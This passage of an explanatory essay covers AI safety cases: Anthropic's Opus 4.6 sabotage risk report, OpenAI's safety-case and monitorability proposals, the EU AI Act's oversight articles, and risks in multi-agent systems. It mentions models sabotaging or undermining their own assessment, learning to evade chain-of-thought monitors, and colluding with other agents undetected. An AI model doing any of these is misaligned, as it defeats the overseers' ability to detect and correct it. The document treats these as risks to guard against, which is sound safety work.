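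METR and a separate team within Anthropic checked the report with access to additional evidence. According to Anthropic, both agreed with the report's risk estimate but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Outsiders need this kind of access to check internal evidence.

#### Internal evidence in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives interpretability a clearer role. One of its four general claims concerns the results of the company's alignment assessment. METR's (2026) review of the report lists interpretability investigations as one of four sources for that assessment, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use, and external testing.

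The report also claims that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment, and it considers evaluation awareness as part of that claim. Internal evidence may add most here. A developer can use NLA readings, like those Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took from the same model, to find the least convincing tests and give them less weight.

#### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases only just before releasing a model. In aviation, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made. This criticism is a reason to design agents for inspection from the start. A developer could then include those design choices in the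 safety case, along with later test results.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would move the safety case to an earlier stage by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult.

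According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone outside the team that wrote the case has to look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If staff discover a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, they have to prepare to pause all affected training at once. Under these rules, doubts about the case, or defeaters, can stop the training.

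The guidelines use internal and written evidence mainly for monitoring. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it. After a serious incident, researchers have to run ablation or resampling experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. These experiments are close to the debugging that engineers would want for an agent, but they investigate the training process and may not identify a mechanism in the weights.

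The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI had described a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During research, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model because it has less evidence that the model is aligned. It uses several layers of protection so that no single failure should be enough to cause harm.

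InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI had proposed monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, as the main criterion for letting models cross a first capability threshold. The company's reason was that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Under such a rule, a developer would have to hold back a model it couldn't monitor well enough, even if it had found no fault in the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the threshold.

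### What European law requires

Two articles of the EU AI Act cover some of what a safety case would, though the Act doesn't explicitly require one. They apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applications or assesses a person's credit. A travel-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions have to state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. They also have to describe any features that help to explain its output.

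Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and avoid trusting it too readily. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

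Neither article requires anyone to examine a model's activations. A developer might meet both with clear instructions, good logs and a stop control. EASA's guidance similarly leaves the choice of explanation method to the company. A probe could help an overseer notice unexpected behaviour, but the developer would have to report how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm, because an overseer who trusts an unreliable probe could be worse off than one who knows there is no probe.

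### From one agent to a group

A safety case applies to a system in a stated environment. For an agent in a team, the other agents are part of that environment. If a company tests a taxi-booking agent with human users and then connects it to a flight-booking agent, the original case no longer covers every input the taxi agent receives, even if the taxi agent's weights are the same and every result about its features is still correct.

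Risks can also add up without any interaction between agents. Suppose a sound safety case shows that an agent takes a harmful action in no more than 1 task in 10,000. If 20 such agents work on every task, and any one of them can cause the harm alone, the limit for the team is about 1 task in 500. Agents that check one another's work might reduce this risk, but copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

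A safety case for an individual agent cannot rule out faults that arise when agents interact, such as the travel team's mistake over time zones. Collusion is even harder to rule out, because HELIOS gave no reliable alarm for agents that had not been told to collude.

If a company states what each agent assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, it can reuse part of that agent's safety case. For example, the taxi agent might assume that all the times it receives include a time zone. The company then has to show that the flight agent, or a simple rule in the shared memory, guarantees this. It can test that guarantee without looking inside either model.

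Some assumptions in a safety case are about the whole team of agents, such as which agents can communicate. OpenAI tests this assumption by having teams of its strongest models try to contact agents that are supposed to be isolated from them. If they succeed, any safety case that assumed isolation fails, even if the evidence about each agent was strong.

The company also has to know when an assumption stops being true. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that suppliers may update a model without the knowledge or control of the company using it. A new version of one rented agent could change the messages that reach all the others. The group's safety case should therefore list which changes require new tests, and the company needs a way to disconnect the updated agent until the tests are complete.
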